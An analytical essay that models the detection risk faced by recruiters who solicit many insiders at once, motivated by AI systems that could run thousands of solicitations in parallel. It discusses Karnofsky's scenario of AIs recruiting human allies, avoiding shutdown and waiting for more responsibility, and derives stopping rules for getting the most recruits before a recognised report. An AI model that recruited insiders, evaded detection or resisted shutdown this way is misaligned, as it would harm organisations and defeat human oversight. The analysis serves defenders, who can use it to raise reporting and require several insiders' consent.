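# Detection risk when many insiders are solicited at once

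## The argument and the terms it uses

Spies, criminals and business rivals who want something from inside an organisation often look for someone there to get it for them. Asking is risky because the person may refuse and then tell an employer or the police. According to an old argument, this risk adds up, so a recruiter who asks many people ends up exposed and would have done better to ask few. Niccolò Machiavelli made a version of this argument about plots against princes in the early sixteenth century, in *Of Conspiracies*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy*. The prospect of AI systems that can hold a great many conversations at once gives a new reason to question it.

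Suppose a recruiter needs three insiders at a company with a few thousand staff. The recruiter could spend months studying people and then ask five of them, or could write to five hundred and see who answers. Asking five may well yield fewer than three recruits, perhaps none. Writing to five hundred makes three recruits much more likely, but it also puts the request in front of hundreds of people who want nothing to do with it, and any of them can report it to the security office. On the old argument, writing to five hundred is self-defeating. Whether that is right depends largely on what happens after someone reports the request, which the short form of the argument leaves out.

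### Insiders and approaches

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, whether or not they do anything wrong. Some writers use the word only for wrongdoers. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about the risks of AI systems inside organisations, defines a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ...". That definition excludes employees who turn a recruiter down, and the detection-risk argument is mostly about those employees.

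The neutral sense is closer to the one in *Insider Threat Mitigation*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that includes contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff among its examples. CISA also counts people whose access has ended. This argument's definition excludes them because they can still sell what they remember but can no longer misuse their access.

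An approach is one attempt to get one insider to misuse their access. Sending the same message to five hundred insiders therefore counts as five hundred approaches, while months spent trying to recruit one engineer count as one. This matters because the argument is based on the number of approaches.

Some recruiters openly name what they want and offer something for it, while others make an approach that looks harmless. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, used the phrase "disguised approaches" for the work of foreign spies on professional networking sites in the UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online* (2022), which also warned civil servants about fake offers of well-paid consultancy. American regulations cover both kinds of approach. Under eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the section of federal regulations that binds contractors with access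 to classified information, a "suspicious contact" can be an effort to obtain unauthorised access or to elicit information from an employee with a security clearance. Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through what feels like ordinary conversation. *Elicitation & Recruitment*, a pamphlet for such employees from the US Defense Security Service, describes it as hard to recognise and easy to deny.

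An insider who mistakes a fake consultancy offer for a real one sees no improper request to refuse or report. But a recruiter who wants the insider to help knowingly must eventually drop the disguise, and much of the risk comes at that point. SPYSCAPE's *Agent Handling 101*, an article on how intelligence officers run spies, calls this stage "the danger zone" because the person who hears the offer might go to the authorities.

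### How an approach ends

An approach to an insider can end in acceptance, a report or silence. Acceptance means the insider genuinely agrees to help. A report means the insider tells an employer, the police or a security service. Silence covers every other outcome, including when the insider refuses without reporting the approach, deletes the message, or never realizes it was a solicitation.

That list leaves out refusal because an employee who refuses may or may not report the approach, and only a report gives defenders information they can use. Defenders are the people who protect the organisation, such as its own security staff, the police or a security service. The recruiter usually cannot tell whether an employee who refused also reported, since a polite refusal looks the same either way. A "yes" can also mislead the recruiter, and an insider who tells the security office and then pretends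 to cooperate still counts as having reported.

Whoever receives a report also has to pass it on. Under the American rule, a cleared employee tells the company's security officer, and the company reports suspicious contacts to the government agency that oversees its clearance. If the information points to actual, probable or possible espionage, the company must also write promptly to the nearest FBI office. The Defense Security Service asked employees to report *any* suspicious conversation and let specialists judge it. These arrangements cover people with clearances. Many companies have nothing like them, and an employee there may only mention the conversation to a line manager, who may not act on it. That still counts as a report, but the argument also depends on what the manager does next.

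### Four levels of exposure

"Exposed" can mean very different things for a recruiter. In rising order:

- Defenders know of one approach. A clerk at the invented company forwards an odd message to the security office.
- Defenders know of the campaign. Somebody there notices that the clerk's message resembles two others and works out that all three describe the same effort. This step is called linking.
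- Defenders have identified the recruiter. They can name the person, group, state service or AI system that made the approaches.
- Defenders have stopped the recruiter, through an arrest, an expulsion, a shutdown or anything else that ends the recruiter's ability to carry on.

People who make this argument tend to start with the item at the top of this list and conclude the one at the bottom. It is easy to believe that at least one of five hundred employees will tell the security office. But the conclusion that the recruiter gets caught is a claim about arrests or shutdowns, and it needs its own evidence.

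Machiavelli wrote that against a single accuser, "your denial will go as far as his assertion", unless the plotter has put something in writing. His plotter was a courtier whom the accuser knew by name, so the prince could have a report and an identified suspect and still have only one man's word against another's. A company that receives a message from an invented profile has the written words but not even a suspect's name.

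Detecting a recruitment campaign is useful even if nobody ever learns who was behind it. Once the company knows that a campaign is under way, it can warn its staff, and that may be enough to ruin the recruiter's chances there. This may count as a success for someone who cares about protecting one firm, but probably not for a police force, because the recruiter remains free to try the next company.

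### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some of the people who refuse an approach will report it.
2. The risk accumulates, because every further approach adds another chance of a report.
3. The people who receive the reports recognise them as real and trace them to the recruiter.
4. Exposure costs the recruiter more than the extra recruits are worth.

Therefore soliciting insiders broadly defeats itself.

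Almost everyone agrees that some people report, but the rate is disputed. If it is low enough, a recruiter could approach many people before being reported. Machiavelli gave a reason to expect betrayal even from people who feel no loyalty to the prince. He argued that a plotter looks for discontented men, but confiding in such a man gives him something to trade for whatever he lacks. The plotter also cannot find out in advance who is safe, because the only real test of a man's fidelity is to tell him about the plot, which is itself "very perilous". Both points apply to a modern workplace, though less strongly where the employer does not reward reporting and employees fear looking foolish.

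The accumulation is close to arithmetic once somebody supplies a reporting rate, provided that one employee's decision does not hang too much on another's.

The four levels matter for recognition and tracing. The premise claims that both will happen, but either can fail without the other. A security officer may dismiss a genuine report as a misunderstanding or a clumsy sales pitch. Or the officer may believe the report, but the only lead may be an account that no longer exists.

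The last premise concerns the recruiter's gains and losses, which vary from one recruiter to another. A recruiter who needs exactly three insiders gains little from a tenth, while one who wants as many as possible gains something from each. Losses also vary, and they do not always fall on the party that gives the orders. An intelligence officer may go to prison, for example, while the service that sent the officer carries on much as before.

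Professional recruiters behave as if they accept the argument. According to the Defense Security Service, approaches are "almost never made impulsively", and by the time an intelligence officer makes the offer, the officer is relatively confident of the answer. The practitioner in SPYSCAPE's article compares the offer to a marriage proposal, which most people make only when they know they will hear yes. This caution is decent evidence that recruiters fear being reported, but weaker evidence that the fear is well founded. Cultivating a source also takes a great deal of time, so an officer would ask few people even if nobody ever reported anything. Recruiters' past caution therefore doesn't show whether they would still ask few people if cultivation took little time.

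### Refusals and leaks

An employee who joins the recruiter and later confesses, boasts or makes a mistake can also expose the scheme. This risk, a leak by a member, differs from exposure through refusal, though Machiavelli treated the two as one and later writers often do too.

The best-known calculation about secrecy in large groups, in Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), models leaks by conspirators. Any of them can expose the conspiracy, on purpose or by accident, and the risk grows with their number and the time they must keep quiet. Grimes deliberately left out exposure by outsiders. Suppose the invented recruiter writes to five hundred people and three join. The model would count the recruiter and those three, but not the other 497, who know about the request and have promised nothing. So Grimes's conclusion that large conspiracies tend to fail does not automatically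 apply to large recruitment drives, which may produce small conspiracies.

A similar caution applies to *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a formal model that deals in part with people who conspire to conceal something in Britain's health service. It proves that the smallest group able to succeed does better than any larger one, because success is already certain at that size and an extra member adds only another chance of discovery. The proof resembles a mathematical version of the fourth premise, but it compares numbers of people who have *joined*, and the recruiter can choose only how many to ask. If asking five people would almost surely recruit nobody, the real alternative to asking five hundred may be giving up, and the claim that small groups are safer does not settle that choice.

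The two risks also respond to different defences. An offer of leniency works on members, and in the same model it makes them the conspiracy's most likely source of exposure. It does little for an employee who refused, because that employee has nothing to be forgiven for and mainly needs to know whom to tell.

### The claim that an AI could ask thousands

The opposing claim is that an AI system with enough money need not worry about detection. It could use parallel solicitation, approaching thousands of insiders at once, before any of them answered or reported the approach. Each conversation would take few resources, so it would not need to pick five people with care, and it could not go to prison. If so, recruiters' traditional caution reflects the limits of human recruiters more than the nature of recruitment. The claim about scale has serious support, at least for the early stages. In *The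 Digital Case Officer* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, expects AI to manage hundreds of the trust-building conversations that come before an offer.

The idea that AI systems might seek human help appears in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay that Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published on the blog Cold Takes in June 2022. Karnofsky supposed that AI systems were coordinating against humanity and considered how they might avoid being switched off. One way was to "recruit human allies" through manipulation, deception, threats or genuine promises of better treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy property, and because everything would officially belong to a human, the authorities might find the danger very hard to detect. Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people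 would manage to act on them in time. He pointed to revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance.

All of that concerns allies who have already agreed. The essay does not analyze the risk that someone an AI approaches will refuse and call the police, or how that risk grows if the AI has to ask many people to find one ally. The allies also need not be insiders in the sense used above, since anyone can rent a server. Extending Karnofsky's scenario to an AI that solicits thousands of employees for their access requires an argument that the essay does not provide.

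Karnofsky's later remarks make that step look harder. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he was very worried about AI companions, which could turn long relationships with people into alliances, but was not persuaded that an AI could talk strangers into things. He also suggested that the best strategy for an AI seeking power might be to do nothing suspicious and wait while people gave it more and more responsibility. Waiting makes sense only if the AI has something to lose by recruiting people. According to the 2022 essay, if the AIs' intentions became obvious too early, humans could attack or shut down the places where most of their servers ran.

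## How the chance of a report grows with the number of people approached

What a recruiter risks by asking widely depends first on the reporting rate, r: the share of approaches that end in a report. Suppose r is 2%. One approach then goes unreported 98% of the time. Two both go unreported 0.98 × 0.98 of the time, or about 96%, provided that the second person's decision does not depend on the first person's. After n approaches the chance that nobody has reported is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

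1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Approaches | r = 0.1% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.996% |
| 1,000 | 63% | near certainty |

The 63% and 64% figures nearly match because the chance of a report is always about 63% after 1/r approaches, whether that takes 50 people or 1,000. The chance reaches 50% after about 0.69/r approaches, which is 35 people at the higher rate and 693 at the lower. If estimates of r differ twentyfold, so does the number of approaches needed to reach a given risk. The old argument is right that enough approaches make a report practically certain, as long as r stays above zero.

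### Recruits gained before the first report

Approaches can also produce recruits. Suppose a recruiter asks one person at a time and stops at the first report. Each approach ends in acceptance with probability a (the acceptance rate), in a report with probability r, and otherwise in silence. After a silence, the recruiter has no new recruit and the defenders have no new information, so the recruiter asks someone else. Eventually someone accepts or reports, and the chance that this person accepts is a/(a + r).

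After each acceptance the recruiter faces the same odds again, so the chance of gaining at least k recruits before the first report is (a/(a + r))ᵏ. Summing this over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the expected number of recruits before the first report, which is a/r.

The recruiter from the invented company needs three insiders. If 1% of the people approached accept and 5% report, the chance that an acceptance comes before a report is one in six, and the chance of three acceptances before any report is 1 in 216, or about 0.5%. The average number of recruits before the first report is a fifth of a person. If 2% accept and only 1% report, the chance of reaching three rises to about 30% and the average to two. Outcomes still vary widely, and in a third of cases the recruiter gets nobody because the report comes first.

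If a recruiter has enough people to ask and enough patience, these results depend only on the ratio of acceptances to reports, not on how many people silently refuse. If both rates in the first example were a tenth as high, so that 0.1% accept and 0.5% report, the chance of three recruits would still be about 0.5%. However, the recruiter would have to ask about 167 people for each acceptance or report, instead of 17. This can matter a good deal in practice, because a company with a few hundred staff may run out of people first, and a human recruiter may run out of patience.

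Defenders can change either rate in that ratio. Doubling the reporting rate halves the expected number of recruits, even if just as many people would accept. Defenders can also raise k. At the more favourable rates above, requiring the consent of three insiders rather than one for a sensitive action reduces the recruiter's chance from 67% to 30%.

A recruiter usually cannot tell who has reported, and may keep approaching people after the first report. Even then, a/r is the expected number of recruits when the defenders receive that first report.

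### When one person's decision depends on another's

These calculations assume that employees decide independently and are all equally likely to report. Real employees differ a lot. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from a large American university that sent its staff simulated phishing, which is harmless imitations of emails that trick people into clicking on a bad link. Staff reported 5.6% of the messages overall, but people who had reported one message reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else.

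The formula still works reasonably well despite differences of this kind if each person is approached once and the recruiter picks people without regard to their habits, because each approach still has the average chance of reaching somebody who reports. In a small workplace, the differences can even help the defenders. Suppose that exactly two of 100 employees always report and the other 98 never do. Fifty approaches miss both of them only 25% of the time, whereas the formula gives 36%. The differences matter more when the recruiter contacts the same people repeatedly. Ten messages to one person who never reports anything are much less likely to produce a report than ten messages to ten people.

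Differences between *workplaces* are more serious, because they affect everyone the recruiter approaches in one office. Suppose that in half of all workplaces nobody ever reports an approach, and in the other half people report 4% of approaches, which again averages 2%. A recruiter who makes 50 approaches in one workplace has a 50% chance of being in one where nobody reports. In the other kind, the chance of no report is 0.96⁵⁰, about 13%. The overall chance of no report is therefore 56%, against 36% at a uniform 2%. After 1,000 approaches in the same workplace it is still 50%, whereas the uniform rate implies about one in 600 million. Nobody should believe such an extreme figure about human behaviour, because it depends on assuming that the reporting rate is the same in every workplace.

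It is hard to say how much real workplaces differ in this way. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a framework of human factors in cybersecurity, draws on several studies in which workplace norms, such as how colleagues deal with email and talk about security, improved or worsened how employees handled phishing. These findings make clustering plausible, but the evidence is indirect because an employee who ignores a suspicious email is not in the same position as one who has just turned down a bribe.

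If reporting rates do cluster by workplace, an organisation should worry more about the workplaces with the lowest rates than about its average. In the invented example, raising the rate from 0% to 1% in the workplaces where nobody reports cuts the chance of no report from 56% to 37%. Raising it from 4% to 5% in the other workplaces adds just as much to the average but cuts that chance only to 54%.

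Conversations between colleagues, by contrast, raise the chance of a report, because two identical strange offers are harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding than one. Suppose the 50 people form 25 pairs of close colleagues. If everyone decides separately and reports 2% of the time, each pair produces a report about 4% of the time. If each pair instead has an even chance of discussing the offer, and pairs that discuss it report it 20% of the time, the chance of at least one report rises from 64% to 96%. The 20% is made up, but the number of possible conversations does grow faster than the number of people approached. Five people make 10 possible pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 500 make 124,750. When a recruiter solicits a large part of one organisation, r probably rises with n, so a formula with a fixed r understates the risk.

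Knowing that others may be involved can also keep people quiet. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) presents a theoretical model of several potential witnesses against the same person, who can retaliate if acquitted. A witness may hesitate to accuse first for fear that the second will not follow. This seems most relevant when the recruiter is a manager or colleague whom the employee will keep seeing at work, because a recruiter using an anonymous account can do little to punish the first person who reports the approach.

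Clustering weakens the inference that many approaches will lead to a report, while conversation strengthens it. Which effect is larger will vary between organisations, so they cannot be relied on to cancel out.

### What a report costs the recruiter

The fourth premise of the argument was that exposure harms the recruiter more than the extra recruits help. Testing this premise requires counting only reports that the recipient takes seriously. The recognition rate, c, is the share of reports of real approaches that the recipient correctly treats as real. The exposure rate, q = r × c, is the chance that one approach produces a recognised report. If employees report 2% of approaches and security staff recognise half of those reports, q is 1%.

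Suppose first that one recognised report cancels all the recruiter's gains, because the defenders find every recruit and undo whatever they did. A recruit then counts only if that person accepts and none of the other n − 1 approaches leads to a recognised report. The expected number of recruits kept is

n × a × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

which is proportional to n(1 − q)ⁿ. The first factor grows steadily, while the second shrinks by the same proportion with every approach and eventually wins. One more approach raises the expected gain only while n is below 1/q − 1, so the peak lies near n = 1/q.

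When a and q are both 1%, the expected number of recruits kept peaks at 0.37, with about 100 approaches. It is 0.048 with five approaches and 0.033 with 500, so writing to 500 people is worse than asking five, as in the old argument. Even at the peak, the recruiter has a 63% chance of losing everything.

A recruiter who asks people one by one need not fix n in advance. The mathematical text *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a corresponding optimal stopping problem, in which a burglar loses all the takings if caught. Each burglary succeeds with probability β and brings in µ on average. A burglar with takings of S can retire and keep S, or do one more job, which is worth β(S + µ) on average. Retiring is the better choice once S reaches βµ/(1 − β). In the terms used here, the recruiter should stop on reaching a/q recruits. This agrees with the earlier peak, because 1/q approaches bring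 in a/q recruits on average.

Asking everybody at once gives up that option of stopping. When a and q are both 1%, a recruiter who needs three insiders and asks one person at a time has a one-in-eight chance of getting them before the first recognised report. If the recruiter asks everybody at once, the chance of getting three without a recognised report is less than 5%, however many people are approached. Parallel solicitation is therefore the weaker method if exposure destroys everything.

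If a recognised report cancels nothing, the expected number of recruits is n × a, and the model sets no limit on how many people are worth asking. Most real cases presumably lie between the two, but they behave more like this second case than one might expect. If the recruiter loses 90% of the recruits when exposed, the expected number kept is 0.43 at 100 approaches and 1.0 at 1,000. That number has no upper limit, because the recruiter keeps a tenth of the recruits even after exposure.

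A fixed penalty for exposure does not make broad solicitation self-defeating. Suppose exposure sets the recruiter back by the equivalent of ten recruits but leaves the actual recruits in place. A campaign of 100 approaches then yields an average of one recruit against an expected penalty of 6.3, a net loss. A campaign of 2,000 yields an average of 20 against an expected penalty of 10, a net gain. A fixed penalty therefore discourages small campaigns but not large ones. For broad solicitation to be self-defeating, the loss has to grow with the campaign, which in practice means that the defenders must find the recruits or at least make their access useless.

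Much of the dispute depends on this assumption about how much a report exposes. Two people who agree on every reporting rate can still disagree about the limit. It is near 1/q if the first betrayal brings down the whole spy ring, but there is no limit if the recruiter loses only an email account. A warning to staff may stop further recruitment but leave three earlier recruits in place.

### How soon the first report arrives

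Approaching more employees at once shortens the expected wait for the first report, which leaves a recruiter less time to finish before anyone reports. A thousand approaches at a 2% reporting rate produce 20 eventual reporters on average. Assume these reporters take an average of five days each, and that their delays are independent and exponentially distributed, meaning that someone who has not yet reported is always equally likely to do so in the next hour. Each then reports at a rate of a fifth per day. Twenty of them together produce reports at an initial rate of four per day, so the average wait for the first is a quarter of a day, or six hours, compared with five days for a single reporter.

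Acceptances also come in faster. If 1% of the thousand accept, the recruiter will get ten recruits as well as 20 reports. If both kinds of answer take equally long, they arrive in random order, and the average number of acceptances before the first report is 10/21, or about half. That is almost exactly the a/r of the recruiter who asked one person at a time, so approaching everyone together does not put more recruits ahead of the first report. However, the remaining acceptances are already coming in while the defenders decide what to do, and the value of that depends on how fast the defenders act.

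Phishing offers some evidence on how quickly reports arrive. In a 15-month experiment at a large company, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), about 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The experiment did not involve sending thousands of copies at once, but *Phishing in Organizations* uses these figures to estimate that a real campaign targeting 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, with one inside five minutes "with high probability". If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that soon, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight, so the phrase slightly overstates the chance at the lower end.

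The delays in that experiment also depart from the exponential pattern. A steady rate that produced 10% of reports within five minutes would produce 47% within 30, more than the company saw. Some people apparently report immediately and others take much longer, and the quick ones determine when the first alarm comes. It is less clear whether a solicitation would have any quick reporters. The company had given its staff a button for reporting emails, while an employee who has been offered money may want time to think and then has to work out whom to tell. If everyone waited at least a day, there would be no alarm within six hours, however many reporters there were.

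### Coalition members and people who refused

Published models of collusion use the same mathematics but count different people. *TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) considers companies that host trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer chip meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. Stealing the secrets takes a coalition of some minimum size. Each member independently has a chance d of giving the coalition away, so a coalition of m members is detected with probability 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ. The paper uses an older estimate that price-fixing cartels have a 13–17% chance of being detected each year. If that chance is 15% for a coalition of three, d is about 5.3%.

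*TEEBFT* also includes the risk while the coalition is still forming, which brings it closer to the recruiter's problem. It treats the initial outreach as exposing one person fewer than the coalition needs. A coalition of three therefore exposes two people, for a risk of about 10%, even if the plan then falls through. This in effect assumes that hardly anyone refuses. If the organisers had to approach 30 companies to find their partners, and each carried the same 5.3% risk, the total risk would be about 80%.

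*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* has the same structure. If each of m conspirators independently discloses the plot with probability ρ, it stays secret with probability (1 − ρ)ᵐ. The two models differ on the fourth premise. In the health-service model, discovery comes only after the coalition has got the decision it wants, and the decision stands even though the members suffer for it. In the model by Shamis and colleagues, conspirators who are detected lose the prize and also face a penalty. At a 15% risk of detection, joining is worthwhile only if a member's share of the prize is worth at least 18% of that penalty.

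Neither model can supply r, because people who refused, unlike coalition members, have nothing to confess. A member can also leak for as long as the secret matters. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, makes this assumption explicit in an update of his earlier model, which treats leaking as "memoryless", so that a conspirator is as likely to leak in the tenth year as in the first. If phishing is any guide, many of the people who refuse and then report will do so early.

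The rates may also differ enormously. Grimes derived leak rates of about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year from three historical scandals. At those rates, a single approach with a 2% chance of a report carries as much risk as one conspirator keeping a secret for about 80 to 4,900 years. The comparison is rough because he deliberately chose figures that favoured the conspirators and counted whole workforces, many of whom probably knew nothing. Even so, a low leak rate among members does not show that people who refused to join are unlikely to report the approach.

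A model that includes outsiders can still reach the opposite conclusion from the old argument. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models academics who post public messages seeking strangers with whom to trade favourable reviews at computer science conferences. Anyone who replies may be a genuine partner or may be collecting evidence for a complaint. In the model, posting becomes worthwhile only once the audience is large enough, and it stays worthwhile however much larger the audience gets. This is because the conference organisers have a fixed chance of seeing the post, however many people read it, and only a reader who replies can report the person who posted it. If each of n silent readers also had a small chance r of forwarding the post to the organisers, the risk would again grow as 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

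## How many people who refuse an approach report it

An organisation can't calculate what share of approaches its employees report, because it doesn't know how many they never mentioned. Suppose the invented company receives 20 reports in a year. That would be half of all approaches if recruiters made 40, but only 1% if they made 2,000, and the security office would have the same 20 reports in either case. The totals of suspicious contacts that the US defence agency publishes also leave out unreported approaches.

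Famous cases don't help estimate how many people who refuse an approach report it, because unreported refusals rarely become public. We know about the Tesla employee who turned down a $1 million offer in 2020 only because he reported it.

Estimating r therefore requires knowing how many approaches there were. Researchers can ask people whether anyone has approached them, or make the approaches themselves and count them. Both methods have produced figures, but mostly for requests quite different from an offer to buy someone's access.

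The rate r is a share of all approaches, including the ones that succeed. Among people who do not accept, the share who report is r/(1 − a), which is almost the same as r if 1% accept but more than twice r if most people do.

### A survey in which 98% reported

One survey seems to put the rate close to 100%. For Hitachi ID's *The Rising Insider Threat* (2022), the research firm Pulse surveyed 100 IT and security executives at large North American companies between 7 December 2021 and 4 January 2022. Sixty-five said that attackers had approached them or their employees for help with ransomware, and Pulse asked those 65 whether they or their employees had reported the approach.

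| Answer | Share of the 65 |
|---|---|
| Yes, to federal law enforcement | 49% |
| Yes, inside the company | 31% |
| Yes, both inside and outside | 18% |
| No | 2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so each executive evidently gave one answer. The 2% is one person, and the other 64 said yes.

TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are targeting inside help* drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same answers, that "less than half" of the employees approached had told the police. That counts only the 49%. Another 18% reported both inside and outside the company, and if their outside reports went to the police, the share is 67%. But a report to an employer counts as much toward the reporting rate as a report to the police, so the figure to examine is 98%.

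This figure cannot be read as a reporting rate, mainly because the respondents were security executives, who usually learn that a criminal has approached a member of staff because that person reported it. Suppose there were 1,000 approaches and employees reported only 5% of them. If executives heard about all 50 reported approaches and just one of the other 950, 98% of the approaches they knew about would have been reported. Some executives may have been describing offers made to themselves, which would avoid this problem, but security executives are not typical employees.

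The survey also counted companies rather than approaches, so an executive whose company had seen many approaches could truthfully say yes if a single employee had reported one. If employees report 5% of approaches, a company that has had 75 has a 98% chance of at least one report.

The small sample matters less than these two problems. If sampling error were the only problem, 64 yes answers out of 65 would put the true share above roughly 92%. Surveying 10,000 executives would make the estimate more precise, but the question would still be unhelpful.

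Hitachi ID sold identity and password management, and the document that presents the survey also advertises its products, which is a reason for caution about how common the approaches were. Outside experts had already doubted the results of an earlier round in autumn 2021, in which 48% of executives said they had been approached. In SC Media's *Are cybercriminals actively recruiting your employees to attack you with ransomware?*, the analyst Jon DiMaggio said that a number so high should have produced more arrests and public cases. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future wanted a second survey before believing it. The figure in the second round was 65%, but the sponsor was the same and the question was worded differently. The autumn question was about direct approaches to help *plan* an attack. In the second round, 59% said the contact came by email, and some executives may have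 counted ordinary phishing. If so, some of the reports would also be about phishing.

The survey is still some evidence that employees at large companies report these offers and that word reaches senior staff. The argument's first premise is only that some people report, which is probably true on this evidence. But we can't tell from the survey whether the reporting rate is closer to 5% or 50%.

### When someone in authority makes the request

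In laboratory experiments, the number of people approached is known because the experimenter makes every request. In *To defy or not to defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo put an unethical request to 149 students at a Dutch university. The experimenter described a study that could harm its participants, then asked each student to write a message persuading others at the college to join. The message had to advertise the study as "exciting", according to Fischer and Gollwitzer's *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (2023). Anyone who objected could fill in a complaint form to an ethics committee and put it in a mailbox in the laboratory.

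Most of them, 77%, wrote the message. Another 14% refused, and 9% reported the experimenter.

The students almost certainly noticed that something was wrong, at least if the script resembled the one in *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), a follow-up with 600 students in Palermo that copied the procedure closely. In the follow-up, the experimenter said that earlier participants had hallucinated after 24 hours of sensory deprivation, that he now planned 72 hours, and that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety.

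In the terms used here, r was 9%. But only 23% of the students refused to go along, and 39% of those (9 out of 23) reported it. Which figure applies to bribery depends on how the 77% who obeyed would have responded to a stranger's offer. Presumably most of them would have refused to sell their employer's secrets. If they had then split between silence and reporting as the other 23% did, r would have been close to 39%. That seems too high, because the students who defied the experimenter were probably more willing than average to make trouble. Without a scientist to obey, many of the others might have refused the offer but not reported it.

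An offer from a stranger differs from this request in other ways, some of which would raise the reporting rate and others lower it. Fischer and Gollwitzer use a definition of whistleblowing in which the wrongdoer and the person who reports belong to the same organisation, so whistleblowers must choose between loyalty to the organisation and fairness to the people it harms. An employee who reports an outside recruiter faces no such conflict, since the report protects the employer. On the other hand, the students had to defy a man sitting in front of them, whereas an employee can just delete a stranger's message. The students also had the complaint form within reach. And a large bribe gives an employee a reason to put off deciding, which the students did not have.

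Bocchiaro and colleagues described the situation to another 138 people and asked what they would do. Only 4% thought they would obey. *On the dynamics of disobedience* describes a similar error in predicting the results of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks. Psychiatrists had predicted that 1% would give the maximum shock, but about 65% did. So a company that asks its staff whether they would report a bribe will learn little about r. Fischer and Gollwitzer warn against treating the intention to report as a substitute for reporting, and note that different factors may predict the two.

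### What phishing tests show

Simulated phishing is closer to the recruiter's problem in one respect, because many employees receive the same message during ordinary work and the sender knows how many went out. *Phishing in Organizations*, a 15-month experiment by Daniele Lain and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, covered 14,773 employees of a company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses. Employees who used computers frequently in their jobs reported 22% of the simulated emails, and those who seldom used one reported 10.2%. Employees who worked at a computer every day but did repetitive tasks in a single specialised program had the lowest rate, 7.6%.

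These figures are well above the 5.6% reporting rate at the American university that Hydari and colleagues studied. There, 12.5% of messages led to a click, more than twice the share that led to a report. In the campaigns that tracked opening, people opened only 35% of the messages. If that held for all the campaigns, and everyone who reported a message had opened it, about 16% of opened messages led to a report. So some people don't report a mass mailing because they never read it. A recruiter who mails everyone would face the 5.6% rate, and one who has to hold a conversation with each person would face something closer to 16%.

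These emails were all tests, but the ETH Zurich experiment also allows a rough calculation for real attacks. In its last five months, employees filed 918 reports of real phishing. By searching for similar messages, the researchers found campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, and another 1,534 emails carrying malicious software. Dividing the reports by the emails gives about 3%. This could be too low, because many of the emails may have gone to staff without the reporting button, which the company had given to 21,000 of its more than 56,000 employees. It could also be too high, because the count leaves out campaigns that nobody reported.

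The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches that draws on phishing tests at many organisations. In the 2024 edition, 20% of people recognised and reported a simulated phish, according to Security Magazine's *Verizon 2024 Data Breach Report shows the risk of the human element* (2024). DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes to the report, quotes the next year's figures as 21% for staff with recent training and 5% as a base rate. Reporting is unlikely to have fallen from 20% to 5% in a year, so the averages in the two editions probably cover different things. The gap between 21% and 5% is more informative than the change between editions, though it may exaggerate the effect of training, since organisations that train their staff often are likely to encourage reporting in other ways too.

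The main findings on simulated attacks in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) concern how often people click rather than how often they report. The median rate at which people fell for these attacks was 40% higher for voice calls and text messages than for email. This matters because a recruiter may well phone an employee or write to a personal account, where there is no company button for reporting the approach.

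The content of a message affects how many people report it more than how quickly they do so. At the ETH Zurich company, the number of reports per simulated email ranged from 832 to 2,538, but a similar share of each email's reports came in during the first half-hour. If solicitations followed the same pattern, a more convincing one would draw fewer reports, but those reports would not come much later.

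Many people who do not report a phishing email were fooled by it or did not look at it closely, whereas an employee who is openly offered money for a password knows what the offer is. That should make reports more likely, but to report the offer, the employee has to tell somebody what happened.

### Bribes that people refused

Bribery surveys should be able to supply the missing figure, since they ask the public about real requests. A United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) survey in Nigeria found that more than 70% of people whom an official asked for a bribe in 2023 refused at least once (UN Information Service, 2024). In the same survey, 8.6% of those who *paid* a bribe reported it to an official institution, up from 3.6% in 2019 (Human Progress, *Bribery becoming less accepted in Nigeria says new report*). In an earlier UNODC survey in the western Balkans, only 1.5% of respondents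 told the authorities about a bribe (UN News, *Bribery remains prevalent across Western Balkans, UN report finds*, 2011).

None of these figures is the share of refusers who reported. Our World in Data's *Bribery rates* notes that earlier surveys often excluded people who had refused to pay, the group the detection-risk argument is about. This is one reason figures on reporting by refusers are scarce.

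Reporting rates among people who paid bribes may set a rough lower limit for the rates among people who refused. Payers have usually got what the bribe was for and may fear punishment for paying, whereas refusers have nothing to hide. In Nigeria, 38% of refusers suffered some negative consequence in 2023, which gave them a grievance as well. But such consequences can frighten people into silence, so the limit is not firm.

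The roles in these surveys are also the reverse of those in insider recruitment. In the surveys, an official with power demands money from a citizen who needs something, whereas a recruiter offers money to an insider who can withhold what the recruiter wants. The closest match would be a survey of officials about bribes that members of the public had offered them and that they had turned down.

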